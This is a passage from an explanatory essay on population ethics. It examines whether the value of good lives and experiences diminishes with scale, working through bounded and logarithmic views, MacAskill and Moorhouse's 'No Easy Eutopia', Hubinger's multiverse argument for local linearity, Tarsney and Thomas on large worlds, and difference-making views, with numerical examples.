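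He illustrates this with a grid of nine cells and the function φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Suppose an experience with a welfare of 18 belongs in the middle of the top row. It spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and the five cells touching it, so each of the six gets an intensity of 3 and a value of 0.75, and the world has a total value of 4.5. An exact copy raises the total to 5.14, a gain of 0.64. A different experience with the same welfare, in the middle of the bottom row, raises it from 4.5 to 7.07, a gain of 2.57. Further copies of the first experience alone can never bring the total above 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

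It is unclear how soon returns to resources would diminish in practice on this view. In the version MacAskill prefers, each experience covers only a tiny part of the landscape, and value is nearly linear until the number of very similar experiences becomes large. He assumes the landscape has a limited total value, so there is an upper bound on how much value can be created. But if the landscape is big enough, a civilisation could use all the resources it can reach and still have new kinds of experience to create, so its returns would stay close to linear.

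The Saturation View also differs from the claim that an exact duplicate adds nothing, which would follow if two brains in exactly the same state produced only one experience. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill contrasts his view with one on which an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy in which some background object is a slightly different shade adds essentially as much as the original. A civilisation could avoid those diminishing returns by changing a trivial detail each time. On the Saturation View, exact copies and near-copies both add less as they accumulate, though two copies of a blissful life are still much better than one.

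### Common-sense utopia and upper limits

*No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes a future it calls common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live in our solar system at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. On a linear view, a guarantee of this future is much worse than a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such verdicts seem bizarre, and that this is one reason to think value has an upper limit.

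A simple bounded view uses the function v(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where x is the amount of good in a future and common-sense utopia contains one unit. Common-sense utopia in one solar system then has a value of 0.632, two such solar systems have 0.865, and ten have 0.99995. Using every reachable galaxy could add at most 0.00005 more. On this view, guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a gamble between the best possible future and extinction if the chance of the best future is below 63.2 per cent.

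A bounded view also makes waste less important. A civilisation that gets only 1 per cent of the possible good from each solar system can match common-sense utopia by settling a hundred of them. On a linear view, it would lose 99 per cent of the attainable value however far it spread. But common-sense utopia might contain less good than it seems to. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that its inhabitants might mistreat digital minds, for instance, or fill it with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy. People who find the description attractive may be assuming that nothing like this happens.

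The philosopher Larry Temkin offers a different reason for an upper limit. If an outcome's value is the sum of its scores for different ideals, and each score has a maximum, the total has a maximum too. Beckstead compares this to gymnastics, where judges score each event out of ten and add the scores, so a brilliant performance on the beam can't make up for failure everywhere else. Similarly, Attila the Hun's courage and love for his mother could add only so much to his overall virtue. Temkin himself rejects using such caps to limit the value of additional future generations.

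Beckstead uses two cases about the end of civilisation to test caps on value. In the Last Colony, humanity has lasted a billion years and has one chance to settle another planet, where life would continue for another billion. In the Very Last Colony, humanity has lasted 100 trillion years and has the same chance to add a billion more. Settling the planet seems more important in the Last Colony, as it would be if additional good periods counted for less. But Beckstead suspects that people are mistakenly judging by proportions. He cites an experiment in which participants preferred a programme that would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to one that would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. The parallel is imperfect because the refugees already exist and each has as much to lose in either camp, so someone can think that saving lives has constant value but adding lives doesn't.

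A cap has more trouble with his next case, in which people discover after 100 trillion years that they could flourish for another 10⁸⁰ years. If the cap is low enough to explain why the Very Last Colony matters so little, those extra years add almost no value. Letting the cap rise with a civilisation's potential would make missing out on them a great loss. But then a civilisation that lasts 100 trillion years is better if it never had the chance to last longer. It can even be better than one that lasts a billion years longer but could have lasted far longer still. Views on which value grows without limit, but ever more slowly, avoid the problem more easily because a long enough extension can always add a great deal of value.

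### Ancient Egypt and distant planets

Parfit's example of the ancient Egyptians, which earlier counted against average utilitarianism, also applies to views on which added lives count for less:

1. What a new life adds to the value of the world depends on how many good lives there are already.
2. The people of ancient Egypt, and any people on distant planets, are among those lives.
3. So what a new life adds depends on how many people lived in ancient Egypt or live on distant planets.
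4. But these numbers are irrelevant to how much good it does to create someone now.

Under the variable-value formula above, the value added by a new life of average welfare is proportional to e^(−N/100). If archaeologists found that 10 billion more people had lived in the ancient world than previously thought, all at the average welfare, that value would fall by about 10 per cent. Discovering a trillion such people on distant planets would divide it by about 22,000.

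In Beckstead's version, world leaders commission a study of whether to build a system for deflecting asteroids and conclude that it is well worth the cost, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was created by a people who lived wonderful lives long ago, in a region of spacetime we can no longer reach. In another version, they learn that many happy civilisations exist about 10^1000 light years away. The leaders decide that the system is much less important than they had thought, because the universe already contains so much value. Beckstead says that some people think the news could make the system a little less important, but very few would accept that it makes the system much less important.

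A defender of diminishing value can reject the fourth premise and add that the discovery needn't change what anyone should do. The best option remains the best if the value of every option shrinks by the same factor, as it does when value is a CARA function of total welfare, such as 1 − e^(−x). On the variable-value formula, however, distant people can change whether a new life makes the world better or worse, so the objection is more serious for variable-value theories of that form than for a bounded function of total welfare.

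Beckstead replies that even uniform shrinkage has consequences when moral value competes with something else. Samuel Scheffler has argued that people may give their own interests extra weight against the general good. If the general good shrinks and a person's own interests don't, that person could be obliged to help the poor in a small universe but free to ignore them in a large one. A defender could answer that the duty to help depends on how much the poor would gain, which distant planets don't affect. That seems right, but then the curved measure of value plays no part in setting the duty.

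Another reply is to reject the second premise and count only what the agent can affect, so that the Egyptians and the distant civilisations no longer count. Beckstead objects with a comparison of two worlds. In one, life goes well within the region we can affect and there is terrible suffering everywhere else. In the other, the suffering is in our region and life goes well everywhere else. If the rest of the universe is much larger than our region, the second world is clearly better, but a measure confined to our region ranks it as worse. One could use the restricted measure only to guide choices, not to rank worlds. But then, strangely for a view about doing good, acting for the best would no longer mean choosing the action with the best overall outcome.

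The appeal to variety makes the fourth premise less obvious. On the Saturation View, the Egyptians reduce the value of a new experience only if many of them had very similar experiences. The claim that the ten-billionth near-copy of an experience adds less value than the first is more plausible than the claim that a person matters less because the universe is crowded. Still, the view implies that we can't say how much good we do here without knowing about experiences in inaccessible galaxies.

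Finally, a defender of caps can point out that every population theory has implications that are hard to accept. Arrhenius (2000) proves that no theory can satisfy all of a set of conditions he discusses. Beckstead gives an informal example that applies to caps. It seems better to have twice as many good periods of history if each is only slightly less good, and it seems that enough excellent periods are better than any number of periods barely worth having. Yet we can apparently get from the excellent history to the barely worthwhile one by repeatedly doubling the number of periods and slightly lowering their quality. If "better than" is transitive, these claims can't all be true. Someone who accepts a cap has reason to reject the first claim, because more periods eventually add almost nothing. Someone who treats periods as separable has to reject one of the others.

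Beckstead lists the problems with each view in a table and concludes that separability across periods has the least serious ones. That conclusion depends on which cases he included, and several of them are about extinction, where he thinks caps on value look worst. So the Egyptian objection doesn't refute diminishing value by itself. But the problems with other views don't explain why the Egyptians should matter to present choices, and most people still find it easier to believe that they don't.

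### Counting goods and bads separately or together

The function v(x) = 1 − e^(−x) gives the value of an amount x of good. Futures also contain bad things, such as lives of misery, so a bounded view needs a rule for combining goods and bads. Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of bad offsets one unit of good on a linear view. A separate view applies the curve to goods and bads separately, and if it treats them symmetrically, the value of a future is v(g) − v(b). A joint view subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the curve, so the value is v(g − b) if there is more good than bad, and −v(b − g) if there is more bad.

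If g is 10 and b is 1, the joint view gives v(9), which is 0.9999. The separate view gives 0.99995 − 0.632, or about 0.368. On the separate view, the value of the goods is already so close to its ceiling that nine more units would barely offset the one unit of bad.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to a civilisation that has spread to all 10²² stars within reach. Suppose it uses one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star system's worth, for bad things and the rest for good ones. If common-sense utopia around one star is worth at least half of the maximum, then on a symmetric separate view one star system's worth of bads subtracts at least half of the maximum. With v(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where x is the number of star systems, the civilisation has a value of 0.368 out of a maximum of 1. The same share of today's global wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, would be about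 four millionths of a cent.

The result is less strange in absolute terms. A star system's worth of bads is as bad as a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at a time are good. Someone who thinks that common-sense utopia contains most of the value anyone could want might well think that misery on that scale would be an immense loss, whatever was happening elsewhere. What is harder to accept is how the separate view treats growth. If every settled star system devotes 1 per cent of its resources to bads, settling more of them helps at first and then does great harm:

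| Star systems settled | Value if goods and bads count separately | Value if they count jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The total value of goods reaches its limit after a few solar systems, while the total disvalue of bads is still far from its own limit. A thousand mostly happy solar systems are then barely better than extinction, and much worse than one such system alone.

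The demands of the separate view depend on what counts as a bad. If the units are whole lives, a headache in a happy life only makes that life slightly less good. If the units are experiences, every headache counts as a bad, and a large civilisation would have to eliminate pain almost completely. Even if only miserable lives count, a civilisation of 10²² star systems would contain 10 billion places of misery if one system in a trillion became one. Something that prevented such failures everywhere at once could avoid this, but it would need to be extraordinarily reliable.

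The joint view tolerates such failures, but it has a problem that MacAskill and Moorhouse call scale tipping. If a million galaxies of goods exactly balance a million galaxies of bads, the joint view gives the future a value of 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the value to 0.632, which makes the future mostly great. Turning a single star system from bad to good instead would raise it to 0.865. It seems wrong that so small a change could take a universe half full of misery from worthless to excellent.

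A linear view also implies that adding the utopia to the balanced galaxies does as much good as adding it to an empty universe, but on that view this amount isn't most of the good anyone could achieve. Scale tipping therefore comes from combining joint aggregation with a low upper limit on value. Someone who wants common-sense utopia to be near the upper limit can't easily give up a low one.

Beckstead raises another difficulty for joint aggregation. If a civilisation is close to the cap, a new period of great suffering hardly matters, for the same reason that new happiness hardly matters. On the formula above, a civilisation with 50 units more good than bad would lose less than one part in 10²¹ of its value if a solar system filled with misery. Beckstead thinks this is wrong, because terrible suffering would make things significantly worse at any point in history.

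If bads instead count in full while further goods count for less, the result is excessive caution. In one of Beckstead's examples, a period has a 90 per cent chance of going very well, with a quality of 100, and a 10 per cent chance of going badly, with a quality of −100. If earlier good periods have cut the value of further good ones by 95 per cent, the expected value is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100, or −5.5. A dull period with a quality of 0 would then be better than this gamble, despite its 90 per cent chance of going very well.

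### How bad things can get

The symmetric formulas above have a lower limit of −1 as well as an upper limit of 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse think any lower limit that makes a practical difference is implausible. Suppose a world contains 30 units of bad and no good. On the separate view, the value of the bads is already within 10⁻¹³ of the lower limit. Adding 10²² more units of bad would therefore be worthwhile if it also produced a thousandth of a unit of good.

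On the joint view, the problem appears in gambles. A world with 10 units more bad than good has a value of −0.99995. Suppose a coin flip would either add 10 units of good, raising that value to 0, or add further misery, lowering it to almost −1. The expected value is about −0.5 however much misery is at stake, so the gamble always counts as a large improvement.

Removing the lower limit on value makes extinction look attractive. If goods can never be worth more than 1 but bads count linearly, a one-in-a-million chance of filling 10²² star systems with misery has an expected value of −10¹⁶. No chance of utopia can make up for that. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that extinction might not look better if aliens would then settle our part of the universe and were even more likely than we are to fill it with suffering.

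A limit on bads that is further from zero than the limit on goods lies between these two cases. Suppose the worst future is ten times as bad as the best is good. On the separate view, one star system's worth of bads then subtracts 6.32, so a civilisation containing such a system is worse than extinction even if it fills every other reachable star with happiness. Setting the upper limit much further from zero than the lower one has the opposite fault, since a large enough future would be good even if it contained far more misery than happiness.

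### How many views make a near-best future easy to reach

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view easygoing if a wide range of futures come close to the best feasible one in value, and fussy if only a narrow range do. They conclude that few bounded views are easygoing. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, or is very high, they think the view is nearly linear in practice and therefore fussy. If the limit is low and applies only to what humanity adds, the view is still fussy about bads when it counts goods and bads separately. They agree that such a view is easygoing when it counts goods and bads together, but they think scale tipping, the tendency to favour extinction and the problems of measuring only humanity's contribution make it implausible.

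This conclusion concerns kinds of view, and the number of kinds doesn't determine how much credence each deserves. Someone could reasonably give most of their credence to the remaining kind if they are more confident that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be than that scale tipping is absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasons for doubting that kind are largely intuitions about extreme cases, as are the reasons for doubting linear views.

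They also consider only views that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these axioms is completeness, which requires that a view can rank any two prospects, and they call it a very substantive assumption. Someone might think that a happy solar system and a happy galaxy are both wonderful, but that neither is better than the other and that they aren't equally good or precisely comparable either. The argument doesn't show that such a person should regard common-sense utopia as falling far short.

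"Easy to reach" also means easy without anyone trying harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. A civilisation that cared intensely about preventing misery might satisfy even the separate view. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave the question of whether people will aim at the good to a later essay.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's decision to set aside unbounded views with diminishing returns also matters more than it first appears. Suppose value is ln(1 + R), where R is the number of star systems put to ideal use and there are no bads. All 10²² systems have a value of about 50.7, and 10¹¹ systems have half of that. On their figures, 10¹¹ stars is about a fifth of the stars in an average galaxy. Common-sense utopia around one star would still have only 1.4 per cent of the attainable value, but a civilisation could reach a mostly great future without leaving the Milky Way. This calculation,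 like the case for easygoing bounded views, assumes that nothing outside humanity's reach affects where on the curve humanity starts.

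## Whether a very large universe makes every view locally linear

Most of the good that ever exists may lie beyond humanity's reach, in the past, in distant galaxies or in other universes. If moral value depends on the total amount of good, then humanity adds only a tiny amount to that total. A curved function is almost straight over a tiny change, as Bernoulli noticed about money, so a view with diminishing returns might treat our choices almost exactly as a linear view does.

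The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued for this conclusion. He uses "happy humans" as a stand-in for whatever someone ultimately values. His argument runs as follows:

1. Value rises smoothly with the number of happy humans, probably with diminishing returns.
2. We live in an enormous multiverse. Hubinger relies on the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, but any other large multiverse would do.
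3. The total number of happy humans is therefore gigantic, and nothing we do changes it by much.
4. So our choices move the total along only a very short stretch of the curve.
5. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, and this one slopes upwards.
6. So value is linear in the number of happy humans we add.

Hubinger says explicitly that this is not an argument for linear returns to money. Getting from lives to resources still takes the replication premise.

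### How short the stretch has to be

Suppose N good lives exist whatever we do, and we can add n more. A Taylor expansion gives the value we add:

v(N + n) − v(N) = v′(N)·n + ½v″(N)·n² + …

The first term is linear in n, and the second is the main correction for the curvature of v. The correction is small relative to the first term if n times the Arrow–Pratt measure, −v″(N)/v′(N), is much less than 1.

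For v = ln N the measure is 1/N, so value is nearly linear in n whenever n is much smaller than N. With 10²⁰ background lives, adding 10¹⁰ lives raises value by about 10⁻¹⁰ − 0.5 × 10⁻²⁰, and adding 2 × 10¹⁰ raises it by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ − 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Doubling the number of added lives therefore doubles the added value, less about one part in 20 billion. If there were only 10¹⁰ background lives, the gains would be 0.693 and 1.099, so twice as many lives would add only 1.58 times as much value. In the larger world, someone with this view would give up a sure 10¹⁰ lives for a 51 per cent chance of twice as many, but in the smaller one they would want a chance of more than 63 per cent.

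But the argument doesn't work for every smooth curve. The Arrow–Pratt measure of a CARA function is the same at every N, so a larger background doesn't make the function closer to linear. If v = 1 − e^(−N/10¹⁰), adding 2 × 10¹⁰ lives is 1.37 times as good as adding 10¹⁰, whether the background is empty or contains 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The fifth step holds only for stretches much shorter than the distance over which the slope changes, and that distance grows with the universe on a logarithmic curve but not on a CARA curve. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that a limit on the value of the whole universe makes a view nearly linear in practice. This is true of a bounded function like N/(N + 100), whose measure, 2/(N + 100), shrinks as N grows, but not of a CARA function.

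### Average and variable-value views

Hubinger's argument concerns functions of a total. Average utilitarianism and variable-value theories also depend on how well off people are on average, so they need separate treatment. Tarsney and Thomas prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many such theories come to agree with additive ones as the background population grows. Their proof assumes that the background population is finite and the same whichever option we choose, and that its average welfare, or for some theories its whole distribution of welfare, stays fixed as it grows.

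To prove this for average utilitarianism, suppose we add n people with an average welfare of x to a background of Z people with an average welfare of c. The world's average welfare changes by n(x − c)/(n + Z). When Z is far larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the value of what we add is almost proportional to n(x − c). This is the value that critical-level utilitarianism assigns when its threshold is c. The two theories therefore agree about which options are better and, to any desired precision, about how much better they are.

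For example, suppose we can create either 10 billion people with a welfare of 2 or a trillion people with a welfare of 1. With no background population, average utilitarianism favours the smaller group. If the background averages 0 and has more than about 10.2 billion members, it favours the larger group, as total utilitarianism does. But if a vast background averages 1.5, adding people with a welfare of 1 makes the world worse according to average utilitarianism, and adding a trillion of them is a hundred times worse than adding 10 billion. Value is then linear in the number of people added, with a negative slope. So in a large universe, average utilitarianism matches total utilitarianism only if the background averages about 0.

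Other theories approach other limits:

| Theory | What it approaches as the background grows |
|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism, with the background average as the threshold |
| Variable-value theories with a bounded f | The same |
| Total or average welfare minus a smoothly varying penalty for inequality | An additive view, typically prioritarian |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism, with weights that level off above zero | Total utilitarianism, if nobody we add is worse off than everyone in the background |
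| Rank-discounted utilitarianism, with weights that shrink geometrically towards zero | Absolute priority for the worse off |

The variable-value theory that Spears and Stefánsson calibrated, average welfare multiplied by N^α, isn't bounded, but a similar calculation works. When a large background population has average welfare c, the theory approaches critical-level utilitarianism with a threshold of (1 − α)c. This is why α had to be at least two thirds to ensure that adding a professor to a world three times as well off was never bad.

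Rank-discounted utilitarianism gives a person's welfare less weight the better off they are relative to everyone else. In its geometric form, the worst-off person's welfare is multiplied by β, the next person's by β², and so on, with β below 1. Suppose everyone in the background has a welfare of 100, and we can add either two people at 99 or one at 98 and one at 1,000. With β = 0.99 and at least 1,135 people in the background, adding the two at 99 is better on this theory, because the person at 1,000 is the best off and their welfare gets almost no weight. Tarsney and Thomas show that as the background grows, the theory doesn't approach any additive view on which making someone better off is an improvement. They consider its implications crazy, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that every view becomes linear in a large enough world.

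Convergence also weakens the case for the theories that converge. Average and variable-value theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but when the background population is large and its average welfare is 0, they imply that adding enough barely worthwhile lives is better than adding any given number of excellent ones. If that average is positive instead, they imply that adding enough barely worthwhile lives can be worse than adding lives of misery.

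Such theories can also be exploited. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in Andromeda, who can exchange messages but nothing else. The Andromedans could create enormous numbers of small animals with bland lives, which would pull the background average close to 0, and send proof that they had done so. The average utilitarians would then have to act like total utilitarians.

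### How large the background is

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, assuming that 10¹¹ were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. A similar calculation for vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. By comparison, about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived.

Someone might object that a mouse should count for less than a person in measuring the size of a population. But if all those mammals were mice, and each counted in proportion to its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons, they would still be equivalent to about 10¹³ people, a thousand times the number alive now.

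Whether this is enough depends on what we can affect. Tarsney and Thomas consider how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. They suppose that 10¹⁰ people now have a welfare of 1, 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2 will exist if there is no catastrophe, the background population has an average welfare of 0, and the risk is 50 per cent. On their figures, the sacrifices below would be worth making to cut the risk by one in a billion.

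| View | Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 2 billionths |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 4 millionths |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 2 per cent |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Any | 2 per cent |

Under average utilitarianism, survival matters far more with a background population of 10¹³ than with none, but doubling the future population would hardly change the result. The result is linear in the size of the future population only when the background population is much larger, as in the third row.

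The 2020 working-paper version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that the answer also depends on how one measures importance. Its measure is the largest total loss of welfare that the present generation should accept to secure the future with certainty. If the present generation would otherwise have an average welfare of 1.5, that loss is 5 × 10¹⁶ units under average utilitarianism with no background population, a quarter of the critical-level figure. The loss grows in proportion to the future population, because the present generation hardly affects the average once so many other people exist.

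If humanity settles space, Earth's past contains far too few lives to make a logarithmic view locally linear. Tarsney and Thomas cite Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² lives. On a logarithmic view with 10²⁰ background lives, the first 10⁵² lives would add about 73.7 units of value, and another 10⁵² only 0.7. The argument therefore depends on there being people elsewhere. The universe appears to be at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations arise independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of them should be out of reach. A background 153 times the size of our own contribution would make a logarithmic view linear to within half a per cent. But as Tarsney and Thomas say, whether any such civilisations exist is entirely speculative.

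### Branches, copies and correlated choices

Someone could avoid Hubinger's conclusion by caring about the number of happy humans in each universe, or each quantum branch, separately. If total value is the sum of the logarithms of each universe's population, lives in other universes don't affect how much value an extra life adds in ours. Hubinger thinks this is as strange as caring about the number of happy humans per acre.

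In an online exchange with Hubinger, the cryptographer Wei Dai gave an example that makes it seem less strange to treat copies in space differently from copies in quantum branches. Suppose there are two identical copies of Earth in the galaxy and one of them will certainly disintegrate. Dai would find this much less sad than a quantum coin flip that destroys the only Earth if it lands heads. In both cases half of the Earths across all branches disappear, but in the first case every branch still has one. Dai wasn't sure this intuition was right but was unwilling to assume it was wrong. Hubinger saw no reason to treat distance in space differently from separation between branches.

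Other participants pointed out that some approaches to infinite ethics resemble a per-universe view. One such approach, UDASSA, gives more weight to people who can be singled out by a shorter computer program. It takes less information to single out someone who is alone in a universe than someone among trillions, so extra people in the same universe may count for less. Hubinger thought the effect would be small.

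Dai also asked whether lives are interchangeable. If diversity matters within each branch, returns diminish regardless of what exists in other branches, because lives on newly settled stars are more likely to resemble existing ones. Hubinger cares about diversity across the whole multiverse. He thought this might even favour putting more people in one universe, since it is easier to make them all different if they are together. They disagree mostly about whether diversity within one branch has special importance, and knowing the size of the multiverse can't settle that.

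A more restrictive proposal is to count only lives in an agent's causal future. Beckstead's objection to measuring value by region applies here too, and Tarsney and Thomas show that the proposal can make people with identical views work against each other. Suppose Alice and Bob both want to maximise average welfare in their own causal futures. Alice first creates either a person with welfare 0 who lives before Bob's choice or a person with welfare −1 who lives after it. Bob then creates either three people with welfare 5 each or one person with welfare 6.

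If Alice creates the earlier person, at 0, Bob ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, so the average in Alice's future is 3. If she creates the later person, at −1, Bob has to count that life and creates the three people at 5, so the average is 3.5. Alice therefore creates the miserable person to influence Bob's choice, although both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5.

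A different objection is that our choices may not be as local as they seem. If many civilisations reason as we do, we may in effect be deciding for all of them. Hubinger agreed that this is the main way his argument could fail, but thought the multiverse was too large, and the correlation between different versions of Earth too weak, for this to change the conclusion. The 2020 version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* notes that treating inaccessible populations as background assumes causal decision theory, under which only an act's effects matter.

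On a logarithmic view, diminishing returns matter only if the correlated share is large. If civilisations that decide as we do could together increase the total by a millionth, doubling what each adds almost exactly doubles the value of their contribution. If they could increase the total by half, doubling what each adds multiplies that value by only 1.71.

Even then, a concave view may give little reason for caution. If a million civilisations all accept a gamble with independent outcomes, their combined gain will almost certainly be close to its expected value. Caution is worthwhile only if they also win or lose together, as they would if the gamble depended on an unknown law of physics or mathematical fact. The same distinction applies in the Everett multiverse, where a bet on a quantum coin pays out in half of the branches, while a bet on a digit of pi pays out in all or none.

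### Uncertain and infinite totals

Nobody knows how many lives there are elsewhere. Suppose there are Nᵢ with probability pᵢ, and an option adds nᵢ lives in that case. If the additions are small, the expected gain in value is approximately the sum of pᵢ·v′(Nᵢ)·nᵢ. If the number of lives each option adds doesn't depend on the size of the universe, each option's expected gain is that number multiplied by the same factor, the sum of pᵢ·v′(Nᵢ), so a concave view ranks the options as a linear view does.

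Linear and logarithmic views can rank options differently if the benefits depend on the size of the universe. On a logarithmic view, an extra life counts 10¹⁰ times as much in a universe with 10²⁰ lives as in one with 10³⁰. If the two sizes are equally likely, adding 10¹⁰ lives in the smaller universe is worth 100,000 times as much as adding 10¹⁵ in the larger one. On a linear view, the addition in the larger universe is worth 100,000 times as much, so people with the two views would have a reason to trade.

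The extra weight on small universes is a further problem for Hubinger's argument, because our contribution is not small in those universes. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that there are 10⁶⁰ background lives, and otherwise believes there are 10²⁰. They can add 10²⁰ lives for sure or take a 55 per cent chance of adding 2 × 10²⁰. In the larger universe, a logarithmic view slightly favours the gamble, but either option adds only about 10⁻⁴⁰ units of value. In the smaller universe, the sure option adds 0.693 units and the gamble adds 0.604 in expectation. The sure option is therefore better overall, and would be even if the chance of the smaller universe were one in a billion. Being fairly confident that the universe is vast isn't enough for this person to act as though value were linear. Tarsney and Thomas's result for gambles likewise requires certainty that the background is large,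 and they leave uncertainty about its size as an open problem.

But uncertainty can also support linearity. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Anyone who thinks more value is better has reason to prefer the dominant option, whatever their attitude to risk. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that with enough uncertainty about the background, choosing by stochastic dominance can capture most of the plausible implications of maximising expected value.

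For example, a half chance of 3 units of value doesn't dominate a sure 1 unit, because it might yield nothing. But the total may also include an independent background value, which could be good or bad and whose probability density falls by a factor of e for every s units in either direction from its centre. If s is greater than about 2.1, the gamble dominates, because it gives a better chance than the sure unit of exceeding any given total. Anyone who maximises the expectation of an increasing function of the total will then prefer the gamble, however concave the function is, as long as the expectation is finite.

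This depends on the background value having fat enough tails. If that value follows a bell curve, a CARA agent with α = 1 still prefers the sure unit however wide the curve is, so the gamble can't be dominant. The gamble also can't be dominant if the background value has a known minimum, since only the sure option guarantees a total at least one unit above that minimum. The value has such a minimum if only happy lives count, because their number can't be negative, but it might not if suffering is subtracted.

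An infinite total is harder to deal with, because adding 10¹⁰ happy people to infinitely many doesn't increase their number, and the Taylor expansion has no finite starting point. Hubinger assumes a finite total, though he expects some form of the argument to hold under whatever theory of infinite ethics one accepts. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that when two infinite populations differ by only finitely many lives, non-additive views could compare them by applying the corresponding additive theory to those lives.

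However, applying that theory to average utilitarianism requires the average welfare of the infinite background, which may not have a definite value. If infinitely many people have a welfare of 2 and infinitely many have a welfare of 0, counting them alternately gives an average of 1, while counting two people at 0 for each person at 2 gives an average of two thirds. Counting outwards from some point in space might give a definite average, but it would make the value of a life depend on where people are.

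### Valuing the difference one makes

The argument does not apply to a difference-making view. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of 1 − e^(−d), where d is the value of what happens minus the value of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The value of things the agent cannot affect, such as ancient Egypt and distant galaxies, cancels out of d, and 1 − e^(−d) stays below 1 however large the universe is.

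Part of the appeal of thinking about the difference we can make is the idea that what we can't affect shouldn't change what we ought to do. In a talk called *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves agrees that thinking this way is harmless if it only directs attention to things within our control. But it can also lead people away from what is better overall. The paper of the same name (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that combining this way of thinking with risk aversion can produce preferences that violate stochastic dominance.

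To illustrate the problem, suppose a village's harvest is equally likely to succeed or fail, and a donor can give the village a small grant regardless of the harvest or buy crop insurance that pays out only if the harvest fails. The table gives the village's total welfare, with the difference the donor makes in brackets.

| | Harvest succeeds | Harvest fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 0 |
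| Grant | 4 (+1) | 1 (+1) |
| Insurance | 3 (0) | 5 (+5) |

The insurance stochastically dominates the grant, because it leaves the village with an even chance of 3 or 5, while the grant leaves it with an even chance of 1 or 4. Yet on the difference-making view the grant has an expected score of 0.632 and the insurance 0.497, because half the time the insurance makes no difference. On this view the donor therefore chooses the grant, which avoids risk in their own contribution but leaves the village with a worse range of outcomes.

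Greaves and colleagues also show that such preferences lead to a strong form of collective defeat. Suppose 1,000 donors can each do 1 unit of good for sure or take an independent half chance of doing 3. The sure unit scores 0.632 and the gamble 0.475, so they all choose the sure unit and do 1,000 units of good between them. If they had all gambled, they would have done about 1,500 units, with a negligible chance of doing less than 1,000.

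A defender can say that a difference-making view tells each agent what to do and isn't meant to rank outcomes. Greaves and colleagues accept that difference-making and benevolence aren't strictly inconsistent. But someone trying to help the village needs a reason to choose the grant when everyone there has cause to prefer the insurance, and the certainty of having made a difference seems to benefit mainly the donor.

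Another defence is to change how the view measures differences. *Better difference-making views* suggests comparing outcomes by rank, so that it doesn't matter which outcomes happen in the same circumstances. In the village, doing nothing has a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 3. The grant improves each by 1, while the insurance improves the worst by 3 and the best by 2. The insurance now scores 0.907 and the grant still scores 0.632, so the violation disappears.

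But comparing outcomes by rank makes the background matter again. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1,000 units, independently of what a donor does. A half chance of adding 3 units then raises almost every ranked outcome by 1.5 units, so it scores about 0.777, and the donor prefers it to adding 1 unit for sure. The donor still has diminishing returns to larger contributions but is now nearly risk-neutral about small gambles.

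Another revision is to compare each option with every other option, not only with inaction. *Better difference-making views* notes that under most of these revisions, whether one option is better than another can depend on whether a third is available. These revisions could also favour some risky bets more strongly than risk neutrality does.

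## Large gambles at ordinary odds

A linear view can favour drastic gambles even when none of the probabilities is small. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill compared a certain common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia twenty times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. If common-sense utopia has a value of 1, the gamble has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 = 2 on a linear view. MacAskill finds it hard to believe that anyone should take the gamble.

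On the bounded view v(x) = 1 − e^(−x), common-sense utopia's value of 0.632 is far above the gamble's expected value of just under 0.1, and no larger prize would change that. But a bounded view can still favor the gamble. If the curve is 1 − e^(−x/100), common-sense utopia has a value of about 0.010 and the gamble has an expected value of about 0.018, so the gamble is better again. A bounded view supports MacAskill's reaction only if common-sense utopia already has a good part of the maximum value.

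Some people may dislike the gamble because it would probably kill everyone now alive, a reason unrelated to returns. A cleaner test would let the present generation live out their lives either way and gamble only with what comes afterwards. Most people would probably still prefer the sure option, but less strongly.

### Doubling the Earth

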